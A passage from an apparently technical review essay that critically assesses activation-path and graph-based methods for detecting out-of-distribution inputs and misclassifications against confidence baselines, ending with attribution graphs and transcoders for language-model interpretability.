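One of the other baseline results can't be right. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, Lacombe and colleagues report that confidence had an FPR@95 of 0% and an AUROC of 64%. A detector with no false alarms when it catches 95% of the bad cases must have an AUROC of at least 95%. Topological uncertainty had an AUROC of 98%, so it may have had little or no advantage over confidence. They calculated topological uncertainty from only the last two layers of the MNIST network, so it didn't cover the image's whole route through the network.

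The best results came from two collections of molecules, MUTAG and COX2. A network trained on one collection was tested on molecules from the other, or on random graphs with about the same numbers of atoms and bonds. Topological uncertainty separated these unfamiliar graphs from familiar ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 99.8% to 100%, while the network's confidence was near 100% on nearly all the unfamiliar graphs. The tests were small. MUTAG has 188 molecules, COX2 has 467, and the networks had a single hidden layer of 32 units.

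### Testing a batch instead of one input

*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) adapts the idea to Bayesian neural networks, where training produces a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Yeh and Yang draw 30 versions of the network from these ranges, run the same input through each, and compute the sorted tree weights as before. The variance of these lists between versions, averaged over the layers, is the input's predictive topological uncertainty. This score measures how much the input's graph depends on details that the training data didn't determine, without comparing the input with its class.

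They use the score to test whole batches of new images rather than single inputs, comparing the distribution of a batch's scores with the distribution for the training dataset. To judge the difference, they repeatedly shuffle the two sets of scores together and split them at random. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a difference at least as large as the original one, and they call a batch out-of-distribution (OOD) if its p-value is below 0.05.

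Yeh and Yang trained three small, fully connected networks, one each on SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, after converting every image to 28×28 greyscale. They tested each network on all three datasets and on CIFAR-10. The p-values were 0.026 or less in all nine cases where a network was tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. They were 0.976, 0.946 and 0.053 in the other three cases, so the test came close to rejecting Fashion-MNIST images for the network trained on them. Yeh and Yang write that the test missed CIFAR-10 for the SVHN network, but their table gives a p-value of 0.026, which counts as detection by their rule.

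The paper doesn't compare the test with any other detector or report an AUROC. A low p-value doesn't mean the inputs are very unfamiliar, since even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough batch. The method could warn an operator that a network's incoming data has changed, but the experiments don't show which individual answers to distrust.

Li and colleagues raise a more general objection to Bayesian methods. As the training data grows, the plausible range for each weight narrows, so the versions of the network disagree less. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, but they become harder to detect because the methods rely on that disagreement. In a small experiment with three classes, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added data. They didn't test activation graphs, but the variance that Yeh and Yang measure comes from the same disagreement.

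### Detectors that don't need a graph

Many detectors use internal activations without recording how they connect. The simplest ones measure distances in feature space, which usually means treating the activations just before the output layer as coordinates. A nearest-neighbour detector flags an image if its activations are far from those of the closest training images. The Mahalanobis method measures the distance to the nearest class average instead:

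d² = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the image's list of activations, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how activations vary within classes. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to differences in directions where the training images hardly vary.

In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) check each neuron separately. They multiply its activation by a gradient that shows how the neuron affects the network's certainty, then map the result to a value between 0 and 1. They divide this range into intervals and count how many of 1,000 training images fall into each. If an interval needs 50 images to count as fully covered, and a new image puts the neuron in one with only 20, the neuron's coverage is 0.4. The detector averages the coverage over all the neurons in each layer, adds the layers' averages and flags images with a low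 total.

These detectors can be compared on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. As *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) explains, the benchmark separates near-OOD images, which come from unseen but similar classes, from far-OOD images, which differ much more in content or style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while digits, house numbers and textures are far. Liu, Tian and colleagues report these AUROCs for an 18-layer ResNet:

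| Detector | MNIST (far) | SVHN (far) | Textures (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.1% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.3% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| Neuron activation coverage | 94.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 89.8% | 92.0% |

Topological uncertainty does about as well on MNIST, at 94.7%, but it trails the best of these detectors by about 30 points on house numbers and by 38 on textures. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lacombe and colleagues used a different and probably weaker network, and Liu, Tian and colleagues tuned their settings on a separate set of unfamiliar images. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a graph is necessary. Topological uncertainty is not among the 21 earlier methods that Liu, Tian and colleagues compared with theirs, or the 22 in *Bounding Box Anomaly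 Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), so its performance on the same networks is unknown.

The confidence baseline was also far stronger on this network. It averaged 88.0% on the near-OOD images, compared with 90.6% for nearest neighbours and 90.9% for neuron activation coverage, so using internal activations added less than three points. Coverage also partly reflects confidence, because the gradient it uses depends on the output probabilities. On ImageNet, activations alone gave an AUROC of 89.4%, the output probabilities alone gave 81.0%, and the full coverage measure gave 94.6%.

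How much the earlier layers help depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, coverage in the last of the ResNet's four main blocks gave an average AUROC of 93.2% on far-OOD images, and using all four blocks raised it only to 94.6%. On CIFAR-100, using all four blocks raised it from 58.4% to 87.0%. That is also higher than the 82.4% from nearest neighbours, so the early layers probably contained some extra evidence.

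Near-OOD images are still harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector based on CLIP, a large model that matches pictures with text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, its AUROC was 100% on MNIST but 91.8% on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, it was 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the ResNet, because CLIP was trained on a much wider range of pictures.

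No detector is clearly best. *RankOOD* (2025) compares 34 methods, and its own ranks second on near-OOD images and third on far-OOD ones. Most of this work uses everyday photographs, so *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) retunes any method that has adjustable settings for each benchmark, instead of assuming that settings chosen for photographs will work elsewhere.

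### Unfamiliar inputs with right answers

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. Its class may be new, in which case every available label is wrong. Or its class may be familiar and only its appearance new, like a typed 7 shown to a network trained on handwritten digits. Researchers call the second case covariate shift. A network may still classify such inputs correctly, so an unusual path isn't necessarily a sign of error.

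Liu, Tian and colleagues provide evidence for both halves of this argument, using a dataset with the same seven classes in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When photographs were the familiar style, sketches produced visibly different activations in the neurons the researchers examined. In a separate experiment, however, 50-layer ResNets trained on three of the styles correctly labelled about 85% of the images in the fourth, so a detector that rejected every unfamiliar style would have rejected mostly correct answers.

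Lacombe and colleagues looked for a link between their score, topological uncertainty, and accuracy by inverting up to 500 of the 784 pixels in each MNIST digit. As they inverted more pixels, the average score rose and accuracy fell, while confidence stayed close to 100%. When they blurred the digits instead, confidence fell along with accuracy, so a graph-based score was less necessary. Both tests tracked batches of 1,000 digits, so they show that the score rises in conditions that cause more errors, but not that the misread digits in a batch had higher scores than the others.

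Another of their experiments suggests that the link can be weak. They trained 45 networks, each to distinguish one pair of digits, then tested the networks on pairs they hadn't necessarily seen. For each pair, they compared the five networks that had the lowest average topological uncertainty with the five that had the highest. The low-uncertainty networks were 14.8 points more accurate on average. That was better than the 6.6-point advantage from choosing by confidence, but the researchers say a perfectly reliable score would give about 50. A network trained on 7s and 4s separated 0s from 1s with about 75% accuracy, although it had never seen either digit.

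The same confusion can make a detector look worse than it is. Li and colleagues took a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and tested it on similar sentence pairs from a different dataset, SNLI. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs, the confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 95% of the new ones. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to detect out-of-distribution inputs. But the SNLI pairs involve the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model's confidence may have been justified.

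Training a network to be unsure about anything unfamiliar can make it less accurate. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet normally on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-10 plus unfamiliar images, for which it had to give every class the same probability. The second network was better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy was over 10% lower on familiar classes with a changed appearance.

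### New classes with familiar features

The opposite case is more dangerous, because a wrong answer may come with no unusual activity. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Fur, ears and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane, so the network didn't have to learn what separates cats from dogs. The activations for the two animals overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

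A better distance measure wouldn't necessarily solve this. Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on their final features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do in advance. The classifier still couldn't fully separate new images of the two kinds. They call the remaining error irreducible, and it was over 5% even for a very large model trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, because the classifier only computes weighted sums of the features just before the output. An activation graph also covers earlier layers, which may still contain differences between the two kinds of image that are missing from the final features.

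Using more layers also adds more irrelevant differences. When Li and colleagues used unfamiliar images to choose which combinations of features to compare, the Mahalanobis method improved by over 10 points on average. But the best choice for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. If a detector compares everything, its designers can't know in advance which differences will matter. Detectors that use examples of unfamiliar inputs have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", but not hamsters and mice.

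Li and colleagues conclude that most detectors measure the wrong thing. Distance shows whether an input has unusual features, and confidence shows whether the network is uncertain about the label. Neither directly shows whether the input came from a different source. For example, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which makes a network less confident even though such photographs are common in its training data. When the researchers used confidence to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 60%.

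The difficulty also applies to graphs. Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary images takes a certain path. The path is rare, but how suspicious it is depends on how often unfamiliar images take it:

odds of OOD after seeing the path = odds before × p(path | OOD) / p(path | familiar)

If one in 1,000 familiar images takes a path and one in 100 unfamiliar images does, seeing that path makes the odds that an image is out of distribution ten times higher. If only one in 10,000 unfamiliar images takes it, seeing it makes those odds ten times lower. Using a path to warn of mistakes would require comparing how often it occurs with wrong answers and with right ones. A class average built from the training data isn't enough for that comparison, because it shows only which paths are common.

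## Ordinary misclassifications

A network that labels photographs of animals might label a wolf on a lawn "husky" because the angle and light make it look just like one. If every unit responds to this photograph as it does to photographs of huskies, the photograph takes the husky path from start to finish. Its path similarity, the share of the connections in its path that lie in the class path of the predicted label, is then as high as a real husky's.

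The path is unusual for a wolf, but a detector can't use that fact. Choosing the wolf path for comparison would require the correct label, which would already reveal the error. Comparing the picture with every class doesn't help either, because real huskies fit the wolf path just as badly. If 990 huskies and ten wolves take the same path, the most anyone can infer from it is that each picture has a 1% chance of showing a wolf.

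Few real errors match another class this perfectly, so the important question is how many come close. The published tests of path similarity didn't measure this, because they used adversarial images, random images and meaningless fooling images. Most of the direct evidence on ordinary errors comes from small case studies of other kinds of path.

### Four kinds of natural error

Networks make ordinary mistakes for different reasons, which should affect their paths differently:

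| Source of the error | Example | Expected path | Expected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | a 4 whose upper strokes nearly meet | fits both the predicted class and the true class | often low |
| Shortcut | a dog with a red patch, for a network that has learned that red patches mean "cat" | typical of the predicted class | high |
| Wrong label in the dataset | brown hair that the dataset lists as black | typical of the predicted class, which is right | high |
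| Rare view | a teapot photographed from directly above | unusual for every class | hard to predict |

These are predictions, and one picture can belong in several rows. The wolf could be a case of similar classes, or of a shortcut if the network relies on the lawn.

Only the rare view clearly fits the idea that an unusual path warns of a mistake, and even then the network may answer correctly. A mislabelled image is different because its path is unusual for the label it has in the dataset. Someone checking the dataset has that label, so they can compare the image's path with the usual paths for that label. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues list finding mislabelled images as one use of ChannelExplorer, their tool for comparing activations. Comparing paths might therefore help to clean a labelled dataset even if it can't catch the same network's errors on new images.

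### Errors on common and rare paths

The cats and dogs with coloured patches show two of these patterns. Kroeger and Bindschaedler found three main cluster paths among the 10,000 images:

| Path | Usual patch | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | blue | 52 | 4,526 |
| 1→0→0→0 | red | 4,531 | 41 |
| 1→0→0→2 | mixed colours | 416 | 431 |

The network's answers for each path aren't given. If the network labelled everything on the blue path "dog" and everything on the red path "cat", it got 93 of these 9,150 images wrong, or about 1%. Like the wolf, those 93 images would have taken a very common path to a wrong answer.

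The mixed path better supports the idea that unusual paths warn of errors. It contains only about 8% of the images, but if the network was guessing on them, it made about 420 mistakes there, over four-fifths of the total. However, this path differs from the red one only in the last layer, where the activations are the output scores. The extra cluster probably contains images whose two scores are close together. If so, low confidence would identify the same images without tracing paths.

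Kroeger and Bindschaedler also randomised the patch colours, which reduced the network's accuracy from 96.5% to 54%. The paths still grouped images by patch, so each path now contained cats and dogs in nearly equal numbers. Anyone who looked at the images on each path could see that the network relied on the patches. But the paths gave almost no indication of which answers were wrong, though nearly half were.

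Their other case study used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They trained a network to label people as bald or as having black, blond, brown or grey hair, and it was 87% accurate on new photographs. They then traced 10,000 training images and examined the pictures on a few paths. One blond path had 32 pictures on display, all labelled correctly. Another had eight, four of which the network had mislabelled.

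Four errors in eight is a high rate, but the sample is very small. The 95% confidence interval for the path's true error rate runs from about 16% to 84%. The network was wrong about 10% of the time on training images, and at that rate a group of eight would contain four or more errors only about 0.5% of the time. But if someone looked through 40 such groups, they would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one with that many errors. Kroeger and Bindschaedler chose the paths to illustrate what the network had learned, and didn't test whether rare paths have more errors in general.

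The eight pictures also don't show that an unusual route caused the mistakes. All show very light brown hair in a similar style, and the researchers suspect that the labels are wrong or the cases ambiguous. A photograph on the border between blond and brown would probably also get a low confidence score, but the researchers don't report confidence for these images.

Some of the other errors look more like the wolf. On a path of men in formal suits with dark grey hair, the one mislabelled picture looked like the rest. On a path of men in business clothes with short, dark hair, the network answered "brown" for every picture, but the dataset listed five of the 16 shown as black-haired. Those five also looked like the others, so the path would have given no reason to doubt the answers.

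Cluster paths also leave out some of what determines the network's answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second model to predict the hair network's answer from the path alone, and it was right at most about 90% of the time. Its error rate was about the same as the hair network's own error rate in identifying hair.

### When the path changes but the answer doesn't

If an unusual path is a useful warning, harmless changes to an image shouldn't alter the path much. Kroeger and Bindschaedler tested this by rotating, shifting and scaling 1,000 of the hair photographs. They measured path agreement, the share of layers in which the image stays in the same cluster. If the path 2→1→2→4 becomes 2→1→3→4, the agreement is 75%.

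| Change to the image | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation by 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Shift by up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| Shift by up to 5%, scaling by up to 10% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| All three | 77.4% | 90.4% |

Accuracy starts at 100%, so it evidently measures how often the network kept its original answers rather than how often it matched the dataset's labels. Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that paths give an early warning because they change before the answers do.

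The same figures suggest that a detector based on these changes would raise many false alarms. With shifting and scaling, path agreement fell by 22 points, so at least 22% of the images must have changed clusters somewhere. The model's answer changed for only 8% of the images. Even if all of those had changed paths, nearly two-thirds of the images with a new path would have kept the same answer. The experiment also compares averages, so it doesn't show whether the images that changed paths were the ones whose answers changed.

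### Classes that share units

A network may confuse two classes more often when they activate many of the same units. Raj and Mileo tested this on graph neural networks in *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers Embedding with Functional Semantic Activation Mapping*. These networks label the nodes of a graph, for example by assigning a research field to each paper in a citation graph. For each pair of classes, Raj and Mileo compared the overlap in active units with the number of mistakes.

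Classes with more overlap were confused more often. Across three datasets and networks of one to four layers, the correlation between overlap and confusion ranged from 0.59 to 0.92, although a note to the results describes these figures as correlations with accuracy. On a dataset of computer scientists, accuracy fell from 98% with one layer to 95% with four, while the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.83. Raj and Mileo attribute this to oversmoothing, in which additional layers mix information from neighbouring nodes until different classes look alike.

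The results need some caution because the networks used a single random seed, and the mistake counts for two different product datasets are identical at three of the four depths (452, 410 and 406). The experiments also didn't control for how similar the classes already were. For example, machine learning and data mining papers use much of the same vocabulary, which would produce both shared units and mistakes even if sharing units didn't cause the mistakes.

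More importantly, the maps describe whole classes, not single inputs. We might expect from them that a network will often confuse memory cards with camera accessories, but we can't use them to tell which memory card it has mislabelled. Such a mistake should also be harder to spot from its path when the two classes share units, just as attacks are harder to spot when they turn one digit into a similar one.

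Variety within a class causes the opposite problem. In a seven-image example from Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues, the activations for different kinds of shark overlapped, while those for dogs fell into separate clusters. So a correctly labelled dog can be far from the average dog, and a mislabelled shark can be close to the average for its wrong label.

Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025), in *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, compared right and wrong answers directly. Their graph network sorts the traces that particles leave in a neutrino detector. For one event, they searched for the connections in the input graph that best explained the correct answers, then did the same for the incorrect ones. They scored each set of connections by how much the network's output changed without it, and by how much it changed with nothing else. A good explanation scores near 1 on the first measure and near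 0 on the second:

| Answers explained | Change without the chosen connections | Change with only those connections |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| Incorrect | 0.955 | 0.960 |

The scores for right and wrong answers are almost the same, but this doesn't show that the network processed them the same way. All four scores are near 1, so the method failed to find a small set of important connections in either case. Voetberg and colleagues suspect that the input graph has too many redundant connections for this approach to work.

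### Right answers that later layers overturn

Another way to follow an image through a network is to predict its label from the activations at several depths. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to points between 15% and 90% of the way through a network's computation, so each image gets six intermediate predictions before the network's final one.

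The prediction depth is the point after which the answer no longer changes. If the answers are cat, dog, cat, cat, dog, dog and dog, the prediction settles at the fifth classifier. If the picture shows a cat, the network had the right answer at three points, but later layers changed it.

Kaya and colleagues tested four types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and found that in up to about half of the errors, at least one intermediate answer had been right. They call this effect "destructive overthinking". It resembles the case of the altered cat image, whose activations matched the cat path in early layers and the dog path in late layers, except that these images were unaltered.

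The figure is less surprising than it sounds, because any of the six intermediate classifiers could be right. If each had an independent 11% chance of classifying one of these images correctly, at least one would succeed about half the time. Real classifiers aren't independent, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why one correct intermediate answer doesn't mean the network had recognised the object.

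It's also hard to know which layer to trust, because later layers correct some wrong answers and overturn some right ones. When Kaya and colleagues left the original networks unchanged and trained only the added classifiers, the best one in VGG-16 reached 59.3% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 58.6% for the full network. In the other three networks, the final layer was more accurate than any added classifier.

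Disagreement between layers may still be a warning that an answer is wrong. Kaya and colleagues measured it with a "confusion" score, which averaged −0.3 for right answers and 0.7 for wrong ones. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that gap would give an AUROC of about 76%. This would be useful evidence that errors take less direct routes, but it is well below the 93% that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for confidence on CIFAR-10. The comparison is only approximate because the two figures come from different networks and the first relies on the assumed bell curves.

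More recent work has found many cases where a model's later layers overturn an earlier layer's answer, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *RAEE* (2024) reports that in text models, at least one intermediate layer produced the right answer for 90.66% of the final layer's mistakes. But picking that layer requires knowing the right answer, and on a task with only two possible answers, four random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time.

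Early layers can also give a wrong answer a high probability. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) tested BERT-large, a 24-layer text model, on a task with two possible answers. At the fourth layer, the model gave the wrong answer a probability above 70% on about 12% of the examples. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) describes a vision transformer with a classifier at every layer. The model would have mislabeled a simple image at layer 5 if it had stopped as soon as its confidence passed 75%.

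Stopping early does help in some situations. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) gave language models misleading material along with each question. On most of the datasets, answers from an intermediate layer were more accurate than those from the full model. The researchers knew which material was misleading, but a detector for ordinary errors would have to identify it.

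### Confidence is hard to beat

To be useful, an error detector based on paths must also outperform the network's own confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from several research fields that had rarely been tested against each other. Plain softmax confidence performed best overall across ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of familiar classes and entirely new classes.

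Jaeger and colleagues also explain why earlier studies often reached more favourable conclusions. Many tested whether a method could spot unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers. Others changed the network's training, which changes the mistakes it makes. A method could then get a higher AUROC by causing extra mistakes that are easy to detect.

To avoid rewarding this, they recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on up to the full set. For the ten invented answers used earlier to explain AUROC, these error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, so the AURC is about 22%. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one would give 11%. Extra mistakes raise the AURC, even when they are easy to detect.

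*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced method, including those that used intermediate activations, consistently beat confidence across its datasets. It also found that a method's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs did not reliably predict its success at detecting misclassifications.

The closest test of a path-like score on ordinary errors comes from Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*. He trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each image's activations, just before the output layer, were from the average for the predicted class. The network got 708 of the 10,000 test images wrong. These are the AUROCs for detecting those errors:

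| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 92.3% |
| Entropy of the output probabilities | 92.3% |
| Distance from the predicted class | 82.2% |
| Confidence and entropy combined | 92.4% |
| All three combined | 88.1% |

The distance score did much better than guessing, so ordinary errors tend to be unusual for their predicted class. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the wolf example. But confidence did better than distance, and combining the two did worse than confidence alone. A well-fitted combination could have given distance no weight, so part of the problem is probably the fitting, which used only 1,000 images with 76 errors. Gogulapati also used only one network, one random seed and a very simple distance.

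Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, ran a larger comparison on five ImageNet networks. Their test images were corrupted photographs, drawings and other difficult versions of familiar classes, so the errors weren't entirely ordinary. These are average AUROCs for three of the networks:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
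| TrustScore | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.3% | 80.7% | 77.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| CANARY | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, first removes the 512 directions in which the activations vary most, because these mainly separate the classes and confidence already reflects them. In the remaining directions, it measures how far the image is from correctly classified training images with the same predicted label, then combines this distance with confidence.

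CANARY matched or beat confidence on 379 of 385 combinations of network and test set, so internal activations contain some information about errors that confidence doesn't capture. But the gains were small, about one point or less in the table. Comparing images with their predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the internal score by 5.6 points on its own, but by only about 0.2 points once Shin and Kim combined that score with confidence. So most of what makes an image unusual for its predicted class already shows up as low confidence.

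They also acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an image that is typical of the wrong class, which is the case with the wolf.

Confidence therefore remains the baseline for new scores to beat. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that elaborate alternatives rarely outperform confidence, though no single score was best on medical images that differed from the training data. The largest gap in this evidence is that the scores in both tables use only the last activations or the outputs. Connections between earlier layers might contain information that these scores miss.

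### What a fair test would need

A direct test of path similarity would run one trained network on ordinary new images and check whether wrong answers had lower similarity than right ones. Researchers should use separate sets of images to build the class paths, choose the settings and measure the results, as Gogulapati did for his scores. Otherwise an image could fit its class path because it was used to build that path.

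The main comparison should be between answers with the same predicted label and nearly the same confidence. Suppose the network labels 500 pictures "husky" with a confidence between 90% and 92%, and 40 of them show wolves. If the wolves have lower path similarity than the huskies, the path adds information beyond confidence. If they don't, a good overall AUROC may only mean that path similarity falls when confidence does. Repeating the comparison without the last layer would show whether the earlier layers add any information.

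The precision of the AUROC estimate depends more on the number of errors than on the number of images. With 708 errors and an AUROC around 92%, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so a gain as small as CANARY's would be hard to establish from two separate tests. Running both detectors on the same images makes small differences easier to measure. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several separately trained networks, since a different random start can produce different units and mistakes.

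People who haven't seen the path scores should sort the errors by cause into confusion between similar classes, reliance on shortcuts, wrong labels and rare views. Path similarity might catch most of the errors caused by rare views but almost none of those caused by shortcuts, and an average over all errors would hide that difference.

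## Attribution graphs in language models

The idea of a usual path is harder to apply to language models than to image classifiers. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and each can have its own class path. A language model continues text of any kind, and two prompts with the same next word may have little else in common. Researchers therefore mostly study one prompt at a time. An attribution graph traces how the words of a prompt, and the patterns the model detects in them, lead to the model's next word.

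The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to these lists, and the running total at each token's position is called the residual stream. As in a vision transformer, each layer has an attention block, which here copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network, called the MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

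### Why neurons make poor nodes

An activation graph with a dot for every neuron would record the model's calculation accurately, but it would be very hard to read because most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. If one neuron responds to both cities and cooking terms, a heavy edge from it doesn't show which of the two mattered. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes these mixed responses partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them.

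A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features. These features are often easy to interpret, but they don't make good graphs on their own. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that each feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear rule. Tracing one feature to the next through an MLP block therefore means going through all those neurons again.

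Researchers have built attribution graphs with transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate a whole MLP block, from input to output, using more features than the block has neurons but with only a few features active at once. The graph can then go from feature to feature without passing through the neurons.

### Building the substitute

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed this idea into the method most later work follows. They applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024.

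The first step is to train the transcoders. Theirs are "cross-layer": a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU passes a value on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

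ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The research model's 10-million-feature transcoder had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token.

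Next, the transcoder replaces the MLP blocks to form the replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, partly because small errors build up from layer to layer. The researchers had excluded easy cases, where the original model predicted the token with more than 80% confidence. Even so, the replacement model gives a different answer too often to explain the original's answers.

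Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP output and its imitation. They then add these differences back as constants, called error nodes, so that the corrected model's output exactly matches the original's. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture, so the match on this one prompt is guaranteed however bad the transcoders are.

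They also freeze the attention pattern and the normalization denominators at their values from the original run. The attention pattern is the set of numbers that determines how much each position takes from each earlier one, and the model divides the residual stream by the denominators to keep its scale steady. With these fixed, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants, so the input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

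### From features to a graph

The graph has a node for each prompt token, active feature, error and likely next token. Features and errors have separate nodes for each position in the prompt. The edge from a feature s to a later node t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the rate at which the input to t responds to it. This is the same product of activation and weight as in an activation graph, but it keeps its sign, and w isn't a single weight in the model. It sums the effects of every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention blocks:

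w(s→t) = Σ d(s,ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e(t)

In this sum, d(s,ℓ) is what feature s writes at layer ℓ, J(ℓ→t) describes how the frozen model carries that output to the layer and position of t, and e(t) is the pattern that t responds to. The sum includes only routes that pass through no other feature, so each edge is a direct effect.

An invented graph has three nodes: the token "Dallas", a feature for Texas, and the output "Austin". The token contributes 2 to the Texas feature, which is above the feature's threshold, so its activation is 2. If w from Texas to "Austin" is 0.75, that edge has a weight of 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The token also has a direct edge of 0.5 to "Austin", so the score of "Austin" is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

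To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues need to include indirect effects. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their sum:

| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → Texas | 2 | 1 |
| Texas → "Austin" | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The influence of a route is the product of the shares along it. The Texas feature has an influence of 0.75 on the answer. The token has 0.25 directly and 1 × 0.75 through Texas, which adds up to 1. In a large graph, if A now stands for the table of all shares, the same sum over routes of every length is

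B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If the token supplied only 1 of the Texas feature's total input of 2 and an error node supplied the other 1, the token's influence would drop to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625, and the error node would have the remaining 0.375. The replacement score, which is the share of influence that can be traced back to tokens rather than error nodes, would be 62.5%. A less strict measure, the completeness score, averages the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features, giving more weight to influential nodes. None of the input to "Austin" comes from errors, but half of the Texas feature's input does, so with weights of 1 and 0.75 the completeness score would be about 79%.

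These invented scores are close to real ones. On a prompt that the 18-layer model completed with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.37 and 0.78. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 and 0.902 for a newer design over 100 prompts, so more than a third of the influence still began at errors.

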